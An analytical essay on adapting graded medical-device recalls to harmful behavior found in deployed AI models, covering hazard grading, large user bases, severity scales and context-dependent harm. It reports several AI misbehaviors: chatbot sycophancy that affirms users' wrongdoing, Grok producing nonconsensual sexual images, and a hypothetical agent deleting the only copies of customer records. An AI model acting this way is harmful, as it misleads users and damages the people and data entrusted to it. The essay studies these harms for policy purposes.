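# Graded mandatory corrective actions for harmful AI behavior found after deployment

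## How a medical device recall works

Under graded mandatory corrective action, the law requires a company to act if its product turns out to be harmful after reaching users, and requires more the worse the problem is. A corrective action is any step that reduces the risk, from a warning to full withdrawal. Medical device law has worked roughly this way for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts device recalls into three classes by their danger to health, expects notices that match the danger, and keeps each case open until it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the product.

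Whether a similar scheme could govern harmful behavior found in AI models already in use depends a good deal on how device recalls work in practice. Despite the name, a recalled device often stays where it is, and the company has usually started fixing it before any official has graded the problem.

### Correction, removal and recall

*Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the FDA's overview for manufacturers, defines a correction as the repair, modification, adjustment, relabeling, destruction or inspection of a device without moving it somewhere else. Inspection includes monitoring the patients who use the device. A removal means taking the device from where it is used to another place for the same kinds of work. An update that users install on their own phones is therefore a correction.

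A correction or removal counts as a recall if the product is already on the market and, in the FDA's view, breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action, such as seizing it. The same action is a "market withdrawal" if the violation is minor or there is none. Correcting or removing a product that has not yet left the manufacturer's control is a "stock recovery". Companies do not have to report market withdrawals, stock recoveries, routine servicing such as calibration, or changes that improve a device without reducing a health risk or fixing a violation. Software companies ship such improvements often, so the line between an improvement and a correction would matter a great deal for an AI model.

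### From complaint to closure

A recall typically begins when patients, clinicians or hospitals complain to the manufacturer that a device has failed. Federal quality rules require the manufacturer to record these complaints and investigate possible failures. If the manufacturer finds a fault, it decides whether to correct the device or remove it.

The company also has to make its own internal judgment of the danger, well before the official grading, because that judgment determines whether it must report to the FDA. It must report any correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health within 10 working days of starting it, even if user error caused the event. The definition of "risk to health" follows the wording of the two more serious recall classes. For anything milder, the company only has to keep a record.

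The FDA asks a recalling company what the product is, how the fault was discovered, how many units are in circulation and where they went. It also asks for the company's letter to customers and its recall strategy. The strategy sets out how far down the distribution chain the recall goes (wholesalers, retailers or users), whether the general public needs a warning, and how the company will check that people received the message. The company can start the recall without waiting for the FDA's comments on any of this.

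The FDA then decides whether the action meets the definition of a recall, reviews the strategy, evaluates the health hazard and assigns a class, according to its staff handbook, the *Regulatory Procedures Manual*. In evaluating the hazard, the agency considers factors such as injuries so far and the people most at risk. Until it assigns a class, it can list the recall publicly as "not yet classified".

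The company first sends the notices to its direct customers, who pass them on to their own customers. Each notice identifies the product, explains the hazard, gives instructions and provides a way to reply. The FDA's dated guidance on format provides for telegrams, bold red type on the envelope and postage-paid reply cards. Effectiveness checks then determine whether the people who needed to know about the recall were notified and acted on it. The company sends the agency a status report, generally every two to four weeks.

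The last step is termination, the FDA's term for closing a recall. The agency terminates a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts under its recall strategy and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected, even if the company cannot prove that it reached every unit.

Much of the recall process is formally voluntary. The rules on recall strategy, letters and status reports are guidance, but the duty to report a correction or removal is binding. The FDA can order a recall but has rarely needed to. Companies still make voluntary recalls under some pressure, since the alternative is the agency going to court.

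### The three classes

Class I covers situations with a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious adverse health consequences or death. One example is the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, which controls an Insulet insulin pump. According to the FDA notice, the app's dose calculator ignored the decimal point when a user typed a dose below one unit without a leading zero. A person who wanted 0.3 units could receive 3 (Fierce Biotech, 2024), and a tenfold overdose of insulin can cause severe low blood sugar.

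In a Class II recall, the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall reSETO Mobile App* (2021) describes a software fault in reSET-O, a Pear Therapeutics app that delivered behavioral therapy to patients in treatment for substance abuse. As part of the therapy, patients could spin a wheel for possible rewards, but a positive drug test was supposed to block the spin. From August 10, 2020 to April 30, 2021, the fault let patients with a logged test spin the wheel even if the result was positive.

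Class III is for products that violate FDA rules but are not likely to harm anyone's health. In January 2015 AliveCor released a version of its heart-rhythm app, AliveECG, that crashed when people used it. Comstock, in *What happens when an FDA-cleared app gets "recalled"?*, reported that the company patched it within two days and called the episode little more than a routine buggy update.

A recall's class measures how badly the product could hurt someone who uses it, so a recall in a less serious class can affect far more people. Two recalls by Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes, show the difference. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) System* (2025) describes an iPhone app that could freeze on an old glucose reading and stop giving alerts. It had 61,355 users in about forty countries. A few months later, the FDA put an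 Android app for an older sensor in Class I, the more serious class, although only 333 copies were in circulation because Dexcom had halted the release before it reached 1% of users. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2025) explains that this app could shut down without warning, and a user could then miss readings and alarms. The two faults look fairly similar, but one plausible reason for the different classes is that the frozen iPhone app did not affect other connected displays or automated insulin dosing, which kept receiving live readings.

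### One recall in detail: the t:connect app

Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2 insulin pump and a phone app, t:connect, that displays the pump's data and gives users limited control of the pump. On February 12, 2024, the company released version 2.7 for iPhones. The app could crash, the phone's operating system would relaunch it, and it would crash again. This cycle increased Bluetooth traffic between the phone and the pump, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down and stop delivering insulin sooner than the user expected. In *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the FDA warned of high blood sugar and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by a lack of insulin. By April 15, there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths, and 85,863 copies of the app were under recall.

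Tandem began the recall on March 18, 2024, according to the FDA's safety notice, or on March 5, according to the agency's database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024). On March 26, Tandem sent customers a letter asking them to install version 2.7.1 and confirm that they had received the notice. In the meantime, they were to charge the pump before going to sleep and carry backup insulin supplies. The FDA posted the recall on May 6, 41 days after the letter.

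Then the correction turned out to be incomplete. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Urgent Medical Device Correction Update* (2024), dated August 9, told users that batteries might still be draining under version 2.7.1. Three days later, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, with two hospitalizations and no deaths. That is fewer than half of the 224 injuries in the FDA's spring notice, probably because the company counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that needed medical intervention, while the FDA counted reported injuries.

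Version 2.8.2 followed on August 20. Tandem announced it by email and by push notification in the app, and planned to send letters by post. On October 9 it wrote again, asking customers to delete the app, reinstall 2.8.2 and pair it with the pump again. Although the fix was a download, the FDA still listed the recall as open on June 27, 2026, after more than two years. Recalls keep that status while some products remain uncorrected.

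Other software recalls have taken very different lengths of time to close. Brainlab, a German maker of surgical navigation software, began a Class I recall of 148 units on February 27, 2019, and it closed on July 10 that year, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1082-2019 Class I Terminated*, a copy of FDA data. The reSET-O recall stayed open for two years, until June 14, 2023, although Pear had repaired the app before it sent the first notice. AliveCor's recall closed on February 18, 2015, the day the FDA posted it, according to *Recall of Device Recall AliveECG App Version 2.1.2*, an FDA record republished by the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists. In these few cases, how long a recall lasted could not be predicted from its class or the speed of the repair.

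### What the class is for

In all five app recalls below, users heard from the company first. The dates are from the FDA's records. For AliveECG, the first date is the official start of the recall, and for reSET-O, the second is the day the FDA created its public record.

| App | Class | Company's first notice | FDA posting | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliveECG | III | January 9, 2015 | February 18, 2015 | 40 |
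| reSET-O | II | May 20, 2021 | June 21, 2021 | 32 |
| t:connect | I | March 26, 2024 | May 6, 2024 | 41 |
| Dexcom G7 | II | May 5, 2025 | June 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Dexcom G6 | I | September 18, 2025 | October 30, 2025 | 42 |

Five recalls is a small sample, but this order is normal. In a 2009 explanation, now archived, the FDA wrote that it usually classifies a recall after the company has issued it. The class therefore cannot trigger the recall, but it affects how many checks the company makes afterwards and how urgently and widely it warns people. For instance, recall letters in Classes I and II carry the word "urgent", while in Class III that depends on the case.

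For a harmless software bug with a good patch, the recall procedure seems to be a formality. AliveCor told its users about the crash on Twitter and Facebook, never used the word "recall", and had a working app back in the store weeks before the FDA posted anything. The t:connect recall shows why the procedure can still matter for software. If the matter had been closed after the first patch, in March 2024, that would have been more than four months before Tandem told users that their pumps could still be losing power.

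### The European counterpart

The equivalent step in European Union law is a field safety corrective action. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, this is an action that a manufacturer takes, for technical or medical reasons, to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. It includes both corrections and removals in the US sense. A serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer informs users through a field safety notice, and a national authority assesses the risk and whether the action is adequate. The EU has no counterparts to the US recall Classes I, II and III. Except in urgent cases, a European manufacturer reports the action to the authority before carrying it out, whereas an American manufacturer can report it up to 10 working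 days after starting.

### Behavioral harm in a deployed model

Behavioral harm is harm that an AI model causes or contributes to through what it says or does. It doesn't include outages or leaks of users' data, even serious ones. Suppose a person with diabetes asks a chatbot how to make up for a missed insulin dose, follows the answer, and ends up in hospital because the dose was far too high. Or suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear duplicate files from its servers, and the agent deletes customer records that existed nowhere else. In both cases, the system runs without crashing.

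Most of the device faults above were crashes or freezes, so they are imperfect guides to handling harmful AI behavior. The reSET-O fault is closer because the app ran smoothly but encouraged patients at the wrong moment. But Pear had a clear rule to test the app against (no spin after a positive drug test), and nobody has written such a rule for much of what a chatbot might say to a distressed or confused person.

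A heart-monitoring service run by Braemar Manufacturing is a closer parallel to the way many models reach their users. RegDataLab's *Z-0708-2025 Class I Ongoing* describes a recall that involved 41,282 customers and a single copy of the software. Between July 2022 and July 2024, some heart recordings never got the review they should have had because an analysis step in the software was switched off. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, is in much the same position, since the provider can change it for everyone at once without an app store or reinstallation.

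That makes the correction easier, but it doesn't help people who have already relied on the faulty output. In its notice, Pear told customers that they didn't need to do anything further to the app, but it also encouraged clinicians to review patients with a positive test and make sure they got the treatment or counseling they needed.

Some steps of a device recall would probably work for an AI model almost unchanged, but others rely on things that may not exist for a model, such as a known list of customers or an agreed definition of a defect.

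## Grading the severity of a harmful behavior

The FDA bases a recall's class on a health hazard evaluation, in which a committee of its scientists judges how badly a fault could hurt people and how likely that is. Much of this evaluation would suit an AI model, but the likelihood part would fit less well, because a popular chatbot has so many users that a harm can be extremely unlikely in any one conversation and still happen every week.

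### What the FDA committee considers

FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces the rule behind the evaluation, which lists six factors. The committee looks at injuries that have already occurred, existing conditions that could expose someone to the hazard, and the danger to different groups, especially those at greatest risk. It also assesses how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and what its immediate or long-term consequences would be.

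The FDA's staff handbook includes a worksheet on which the committee rates seriousness, from "life-threatening" through permanent damage and temporary harm to no health consequences. The committee rates probability as "every time", "reasonable probability", "remote", "unlikely" or "unknown". The worksheet gives no numbers for these words, and it isn't obvious how "remote" differs from "unlikely".

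The chatbot described earlier, which recommends far too much insulin, poses a life-threatening hazard. The people at greatest risk are those who inject insulin without close medical supervision. The committee also records whether users can easily spot the problem themselves, and here they can't, because a wrong dose looks just like a right one. The committee could determine nearly all of this from a single transcript and some medical knowledge, but not how often the chatbot gives such an answer.

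Some of the FDA's procedure is worth copying too. The committee can reuse an earlier evaluation when a similar product has basically the same defect. For AI, this would save time on faults that recur from one model to the next. A new evaluation normally takes two working days, and while new injury data keep arriving, the committee meets at least every two weeks to reconsider. The FDA also keeps a product's usefulness out of the grade. Its medical staff can assess whether a removal would disrupt treatment, but that assessment must not affect the hazard evaluation. When millions of people rely on an AI model, graders would be strongly tempted to let its usefulness affect the grade.

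### How seriousness and probability combine

A Class I recall requires a reasonable probability of serious harm. If a fault could kill someone but the chance is remote, the recall is Class II.

The FDA's guidance on mandatory device recalls defines a "reasonable probability" as one that makes an event more likely than not. If that definition applied to each user separately, it would rule out some recalls that the agency put in Class I. The t:connect app, for example, had about one reported injury for every 380 copies. Nor does the FDA seem to wait for a large total number of injuries, since it gave the same class to the Dexcom Android app, which had 333 copies. In practice, the agency seems to apply the looser test of whether serious harm could quite plausibly follow once the fault appears.

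Under the European test for devices, an incident is serious if it led or might have led to serious harm, and there is no probability scale. A remote chance of death, which can leave an American recall in Class II, can therefore make a European incident serious. Even a temporary deterioration in someone's health counts if it is serious enough. The test works as a threshold for reporting, but it doesn't rank the incidents above that threshold.

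The EU's AI Act also uses the term "serious incident", but more narrowly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the Act's definition requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. If the person with diabetes noticed the mistake in time, the near miss could count under the device rules but not under the AI Act.

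### The arithmetic of a very large user base

A rough estimate of how many people a harmful behavior will seriously hurt has four terms:

expected serious harms = users × share exposed × chance of a bad response × chance of serious harm given that response

The last term should include only the harm that the response adds. Some people in a crisis would have come to harm without the chatbot, and a good response may prevent harm.

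Conversations with suicidal users are the best-documented case. In early December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief relaying Bloomberg. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If that share still holds, the number of people exposed is 1.2 billion × 0.0015, or about 1.8 million a week.

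The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. The figure also depends on the unit, and was 0.05% when OpenAI counted messages, although that count also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

There is no usable public figure for the chance of a bad response. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use. The company also estimated that the rate of unwanted responses on this subject had fallen by 65%, but didn't give the earlier rate. Both figures count all unwanted responses, not all of which are dangerous.

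The table below assumes values for the chance that an exposed user gets at least one bad response in a week and the chance that a bad response leads to serious harm. Nobody has published the second probability, and both values are chosen only to show how the result changes.

| Scenario | Bad response (assumed) | Serious harm after a bad response (assumed) | Expected serious harms per week | Per year |
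|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.018 | about 1 |
| Middle | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | about 94 |
| High | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 162 | about 8,400 |

The high scenario produces 9,000 times as much harm as the low one, with the same number of users in distress. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing how often its models respond badly in real use. The last probability is harder to estimate because the company sees the conversation but usually not what the person does afterwards. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a general problem with AI incidents, since developers see the dangerous event but the people who could assess the harm don't. The FDA could skip most of this arithmetic for the t:connect app because users and clinicians reported injuries.

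### Remote for whom?

In the middle scenario, a user in distress has a one in a million chance of coming to serious harm in a given week because of a bad response. For ChatGPT users in general, the chance is about one in 670 million. Almost anyone would call that remote, and a behavior with a remote chance of causing death is Class II.

The same numbers support a Class I rating when the probability is calculated across all users. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one in a period is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number for that period. With 1.8 expected harms a week, the chance of at least one in a week is 83%. That is more likely than not, so it meets the FDA's definition of a reasonable probability.

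The length of the period can also change the class. In the low scenario, the chance of at least one serious harm is under 2% in a week but about 61% in a year.

Device regulators can usually ignore this ambiguity because their products have far fewer users. If the 85,863 copies of the t:connect app had carried the same risk per user as the middle scenario, they would have caused one serious harm about every 150 years. The FDA handbook allows both readings. The committee's summary is supposed to state how likely the hazard is after exposure to the product and how likely users in general are to be exposed to a defective one, but the handbook doesn't explain how to combine the two into a single probability.

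Neither reading works well on its own. If "remote" applies to each conversation, a behavior that seriously harms 94 people a year gets the same grade as one that gives people a headache. If it applies to the whole population, nearly every dangerous flaw in a leading chatbot gets the top grade, and the grades no longer help a regulator decide what to deal with first. The same flaw in a small competitor's model would get a lower grade, although each of its users is in just as much danger. A workable scheme would probably have to replace "remote" with two numbers, one for the risk to an exposed person and one for the expected harms over a fixed period.

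*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI harms over time, notes that total harm can grow while the harm per exposure falls, if exposure rises fast enough. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so its user base grew by about a third by December. OpenAI would have had to cut the risk per user by a quarter just to keep total harm constant.

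### Harms that don't fit a scale of bodily injury

The examples so far end in hospital treatment or death, the kind of harm the FDA's factors are designed to assess. A lot of harmful AI behavior doesn't lead to either, or at least not visibly.

Emotional dependence is a borderline case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The FDA committee considers long-range consequences, so slow harm to mental health isn't excluded. But the handbook describes seriousness in terms of disability, and when a person gradually stops seeing friends, the injury has no clear date and can't be traced to a single response. In a separate post about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI acknowledges that warning signs can be spread over many messages, so a committee that graded one response at a time would miss them.

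Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for low-severity harms like this, which continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. A trigger based on events would either fire permanently or never. They suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For a chatbot, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the share of users who show signs of dependence. That seems sensible, but it needs a baseline, and companies don't yet measure the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of attachment and distress, while Anthropic has studied what it calls "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude.

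A scale of bodily injury can't measure the severity of defamation. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant, who may never have used the chatbot, has a fraud conviction, and the applicant doesn't get the job. An FDA committee would find no significant health consequences and would put the case in Class III at most. It would be better to grade the case by what the applicant lost because of the false claim, how many people saw it, and whether a correction could still reach them, rather than by the applicant's distress.

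Sexual images of people who never agreed to them don't belong there either, for much the same reason. The victim's distress can be severe enough to count as a health problem, but the victim is wronged even if they cope well or never find out. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak of an episode that Gomez and colleagues examine, and some showed minors. The FDA method's particular attention to groups at greater risk does carry over. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI severity scales should make a similar adjustment, since the law treats sexual images of children differently from those of adults.

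A dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused raises a different problem, because the likelihood of harm is hard to estimate. If a model can give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the possible harm belongs at the top of the FDA's scale. The committee can grade a hazard before anyone is hurt by estimating how likely the harm is in each group at risk. But here the estimate depends on whether a capable person with bad intentions asks the model for help, and past accidents provide little evidence about that. The accurate worksheet entry would be "unknown", which none of the three classes covers.

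Incident records may not help, because many of them would not contain such a case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviews competing definitions of an AI incident. The OECD defines it as an event that leads to harm. The AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm, and the AIAAIC Repository, another collection, includes events that could cause it.

Gomez and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing probability by not using one. Their framework requires immediate escalation for three kinds of event, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's parameters, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. This approach seems right when harm would be irreversible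 and there is little time to prevent it. Its weakness is that someone still has to establish what the AI did. In their test, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin triggered nothing, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

Researchers have started to build severity scales that cover more than injuries. As recently as January 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a proposal for a common record format, presented a severity field as new.

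The most widely applied scale is probably the one in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. It runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") and builds on a classification of harms by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A language model applies the scale to the reports in the AI Incident Database. Mylius, who developed the tool, presented it as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025).

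*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also includes a version of this scale. That version has ten columns, such as physical harm, financial loss, privacy, civil rights and toxic content, so it can be used to grade a sexual image or a discriminatory decision. It has no column for psychological harm or damage to a person's reputation.

The top of the scale is also far beyond anything the FDA deals with. Level 5 for physical harm means more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels and sets the upper end of each by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21. The first three levels therefore reach up to roughly 21, 714 and 39,270 deaths before rounding. One example for the lowest level is a bad multi-car crash.

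These scales suit comparisons of AI risks to society as a whole. They are much too coarse for deciding what a company must do about a chatbot that has contributed to one suicide, or five, since both cases would fall in the bottom level of the six-level scale. Some legal thresholds are also too high to cover such cases. California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

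Gomez and colleagues tested a five-level scale on ten cases, and it failed on the kinds of harm that devices rarely cause. The Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots each scored Level 3 in several categories but did not reach Level 4 ("severe") in any, and the scale had no way to combine the scores. Regulators clearly treated both as severe. Both cases still escalated under the framework after the researchers grouped the individual events and judged them together. They estimated that a single Grok image might be at Level 2 or 3 and the whole episode at Level 4 or 5. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their finding that the episode did not reach Level 4 on the scale's written criteria, so the higher grade seems to rest on judgment.

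Adding up the levels is also risky because they only give an order, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT's grades for 1,498 incidents and counts how often each level occurs instead of averaging them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also ranks harms by order. The MIT data also separate direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the grader only inferred. A regulator could usefully do the same, so that a confirmed death and a suspected one could get the same severity level while the record shows that the evidence for them differs in strength.

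### Whether graders agree

A grade that triggers legal duties must be roughly the same whoever assigns it. For mental health, the evidence is discouraging. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages, written as if by people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists had detailed instructions and practiced together for 90 minutes. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, a value close to 0 means the ratings barely distinguish one response from another, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

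Part of this may be a statistical effect. The psychiatrists typically came within about half a point of their shared average on a five-point scale, and if most of the responses were fairly similar in quality, there was little real difference to detect. But they disagreed more on responses that might support suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD, and a regulator would care more about the responses involving suicide. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists held different views of good care, which more training probably wouldn't resolve. One mainly checked whether a response could hurt someone, while another worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again.

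The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood were also highly correlated (0.914), but the FDA's classes depend on separating those two judgments. If experts form one overall impression of danger and record it as both ratings, a rule that combines severity with probability uses much less information than it appears to.

OpenAI reported somewhat better agreement, between 71% and 77%, among clinicians who rated its models' responses. But the clinicians only judged whether a response was desirable, and people choosing between two options agree fairly often by chance.

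Graders agree more when the material is more concrete. In *One note in three* (2026), a physician and a pair of AI models graded the same 20 errors in medical notes written by AI. They gave 14 of the errors the same severity and were never more than one grade apart. The AI models were harsher at the top of the scale, and the physician agreed with only three of their seven critical ratings. The sample is tiny, and the physician had written the grading guide. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

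The best result comes from computer security. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people assessed threats by answering 21 narrow questions about each one. The severity level was calculated by a formula from their answers, rather than chosen by them, and it matched the original analyst's level in 111 of 120 cases.

A scheme for AI behavior could work the same way. Graders would record whether anyone died, how many people saw the output and whether the damage can be undone, and a published rule would turn the answers into a grade. That should work reasonably well for defamation or an agent that deletes files. With a suicidal user, someone would still have to judge how likely the person was to act on what the chatbot wrote, and that is one of the questions the three psychiatrists agreed on least.

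## Harms that depend on the user and the situation

There is often no defect in an AI model to grade, which is a more basic objection to recalls than the psychiatrists' disagreement about suicidal users.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and both get the same accurate answer. One is a parent whose toddler has opened the medicine cabinet. The other is thinking about suicide. The answer may save the child and put the other person in danger, and it isn't obvious what the company should correct. The argument runs like this:

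1. A recall needs a defect that belongs to the product.
2. The same response from a model can help one user and injure another.
3. So when a response injures someone, there is often no defect in the model, and nothing to grade.

Google made a similar argument in May 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued in part that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

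The argument doesn't apply to every behavioral harm. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's customer records has malfunctioned, no matter who owns them. A claim that a job applicant has a fraud conviction is true or false regardless of who reads it. The argument is strongest for advice and emotional conversation, which are also the subject of most of the lawsuits over deaths.

### What counts as a defect

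In the US, a medical device can be recalled even if every unit works as designed. The FDA's definition of a recall requires a violation of the law, which can include labeling that lacks adequate directions.

The duty to report injuries is broader still. A US manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device was or may have been a factor. The regulations list user error and labeling among the ways a device can contribute, alongside malfunction and poor design. If a nurse misreads a confusing pump display, sets the wrong dose and seriously injures a patient, the manufacturer still has to report the injury. If many nurses make the same mistake, the display is probably the problem.

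Product liability law lets injured people sue manufacturers even when a product works as designed. One common test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Another is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family in *Raine*, a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, relies on this consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article.

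Foreseeable users include people the designer didn't have in mind. A cigarette lighter that is safe for adults is dangerous for a four-year-old, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission treats that danger as a matter of the lighter's design. Its standard for disposable lighters requires that at least 85% of a test panel of children aged about four be unable to light one.

Medicine offers a precedent for the other side, since penicillin can kill a patient who is allergic to it but isn't recalled for that reason. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, goes further and proposes that a prescription drug or device has a defective design only if well-informed doctors wouldn't prescribe it to any class of patients. Almost no chatbot would be defective by that test, since nearly all help someone. But many courts have declined to adopt the rule. It also relies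 on a doctor to match the product to the patient, and nobody does that for a chatbot's users unless the model does.

A recall requires a standard that the product failed to meet, but that standard can be about how the product affects a particular group of people.

### Failure rates for particular groups

The painkiller example works because it isolates one answer. A model's output depends on the whole conversation, and a regulator would grade the pattern across many conversations. If the second person had written an hour earlier that they wanted to die, and the model still gave the same answer it would give the parent, the fault would be that it failed to adjust its answer to the earlier message.

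A regulator can measure this as a failure rate for a group:

failure rate = conversations in the group with a bad response ÷ all conversations in the group

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations about medicines, including 2,000 with people in crisis. It responds badly in 60 of those 2,000 and in 40 of the other 998,000. The overall failure rate is only 0.01%, but the rate for people in crisis is 3%, about 750 times the rate for everyone else.

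OpenAI's tests with messages about self-harm and suicide already produce a rate of this kind, although the company deliberately chose difficult conversations. Minors are harder to study because many don't give their real age. Researchers can pose as children in test conversations, but they have to guess how children write.

Some context never appears in the conversation. If a suicidal person asks only about the painkiller, no model could reliably tell them apart from the parent, and the objection holds. A group rate also depends on agreement about what a bad response is, and the psychiatrists didn't agree.

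### Evidence on flattery and companionship

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people or agree with them too much, only partly supports the idea that the harm from a given behavior varies greatly from user to user.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human judgments and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the actions 47% of the time.

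The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

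Cheng and colleagues checked whether the results depended on traits such as demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. A positive attitude to AI strengthened the effect in one experiment, and seeing the adviser as objective strengthened it in another, but the flattery mattered more than any trait. They concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. This counts against the objection because it suggests that some harms come from a property of the model that affects most people similarly.

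A person who has done nothing wrong may deserve some support, but a model that supports everybody is faulty because it can't distinguish that person from someone who owes an apology.

The harm in these experiments was mild, and an FDA committee wouldn't classify a failure to apologize as a health hazard. The researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and they recruited from the general population, with an average age of 38, so the results don't establish how flattery affects a child or someone with delusions. They also tested older models, including GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering.

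The experiments show that an alternative design is feasible, since they used one for half of the comparison. But participants rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back. Companies therefore have a commercial reason not to correct the behavior, which is a decent argument for making correction mandatory.

Emotional reliance seems to vary more from person to person. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and MIT, analyzed over 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. The effects of voice conversations varied with how people felt at the start and how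 long they used the chatbot. The researchers assigned people to types of chatbot and conversation, but not to amounts of use, so people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

Some studies have also found benefits. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article opposing FDA oversight of wellness chatbots, cites a trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health support, reduced symptoms of depression by 51%. It also cites a ten-week study of a similar product, Ash, in which 72% of users reported less loneliness and 75% reported more social support. The Therabot result is stronger because the trial had a control group, although the people in it were on a waiting list and got no treatment. Ash's developers ran their own study and relied on users' self-reports.

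Therabot and Ash are specialized products, so their results may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots. But those results make it hard to argue that emotional conversation with software is harmful in itself.

### No narrow intended use

A medical device's intended use largely determines what counts as a malfunction. An insulin pump, for example, is supposed to deliver the dose the user sets, but a general-purpose model has no comparable intended use.

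The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that about 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness when OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The service gives personalized advice based on users' medical records.

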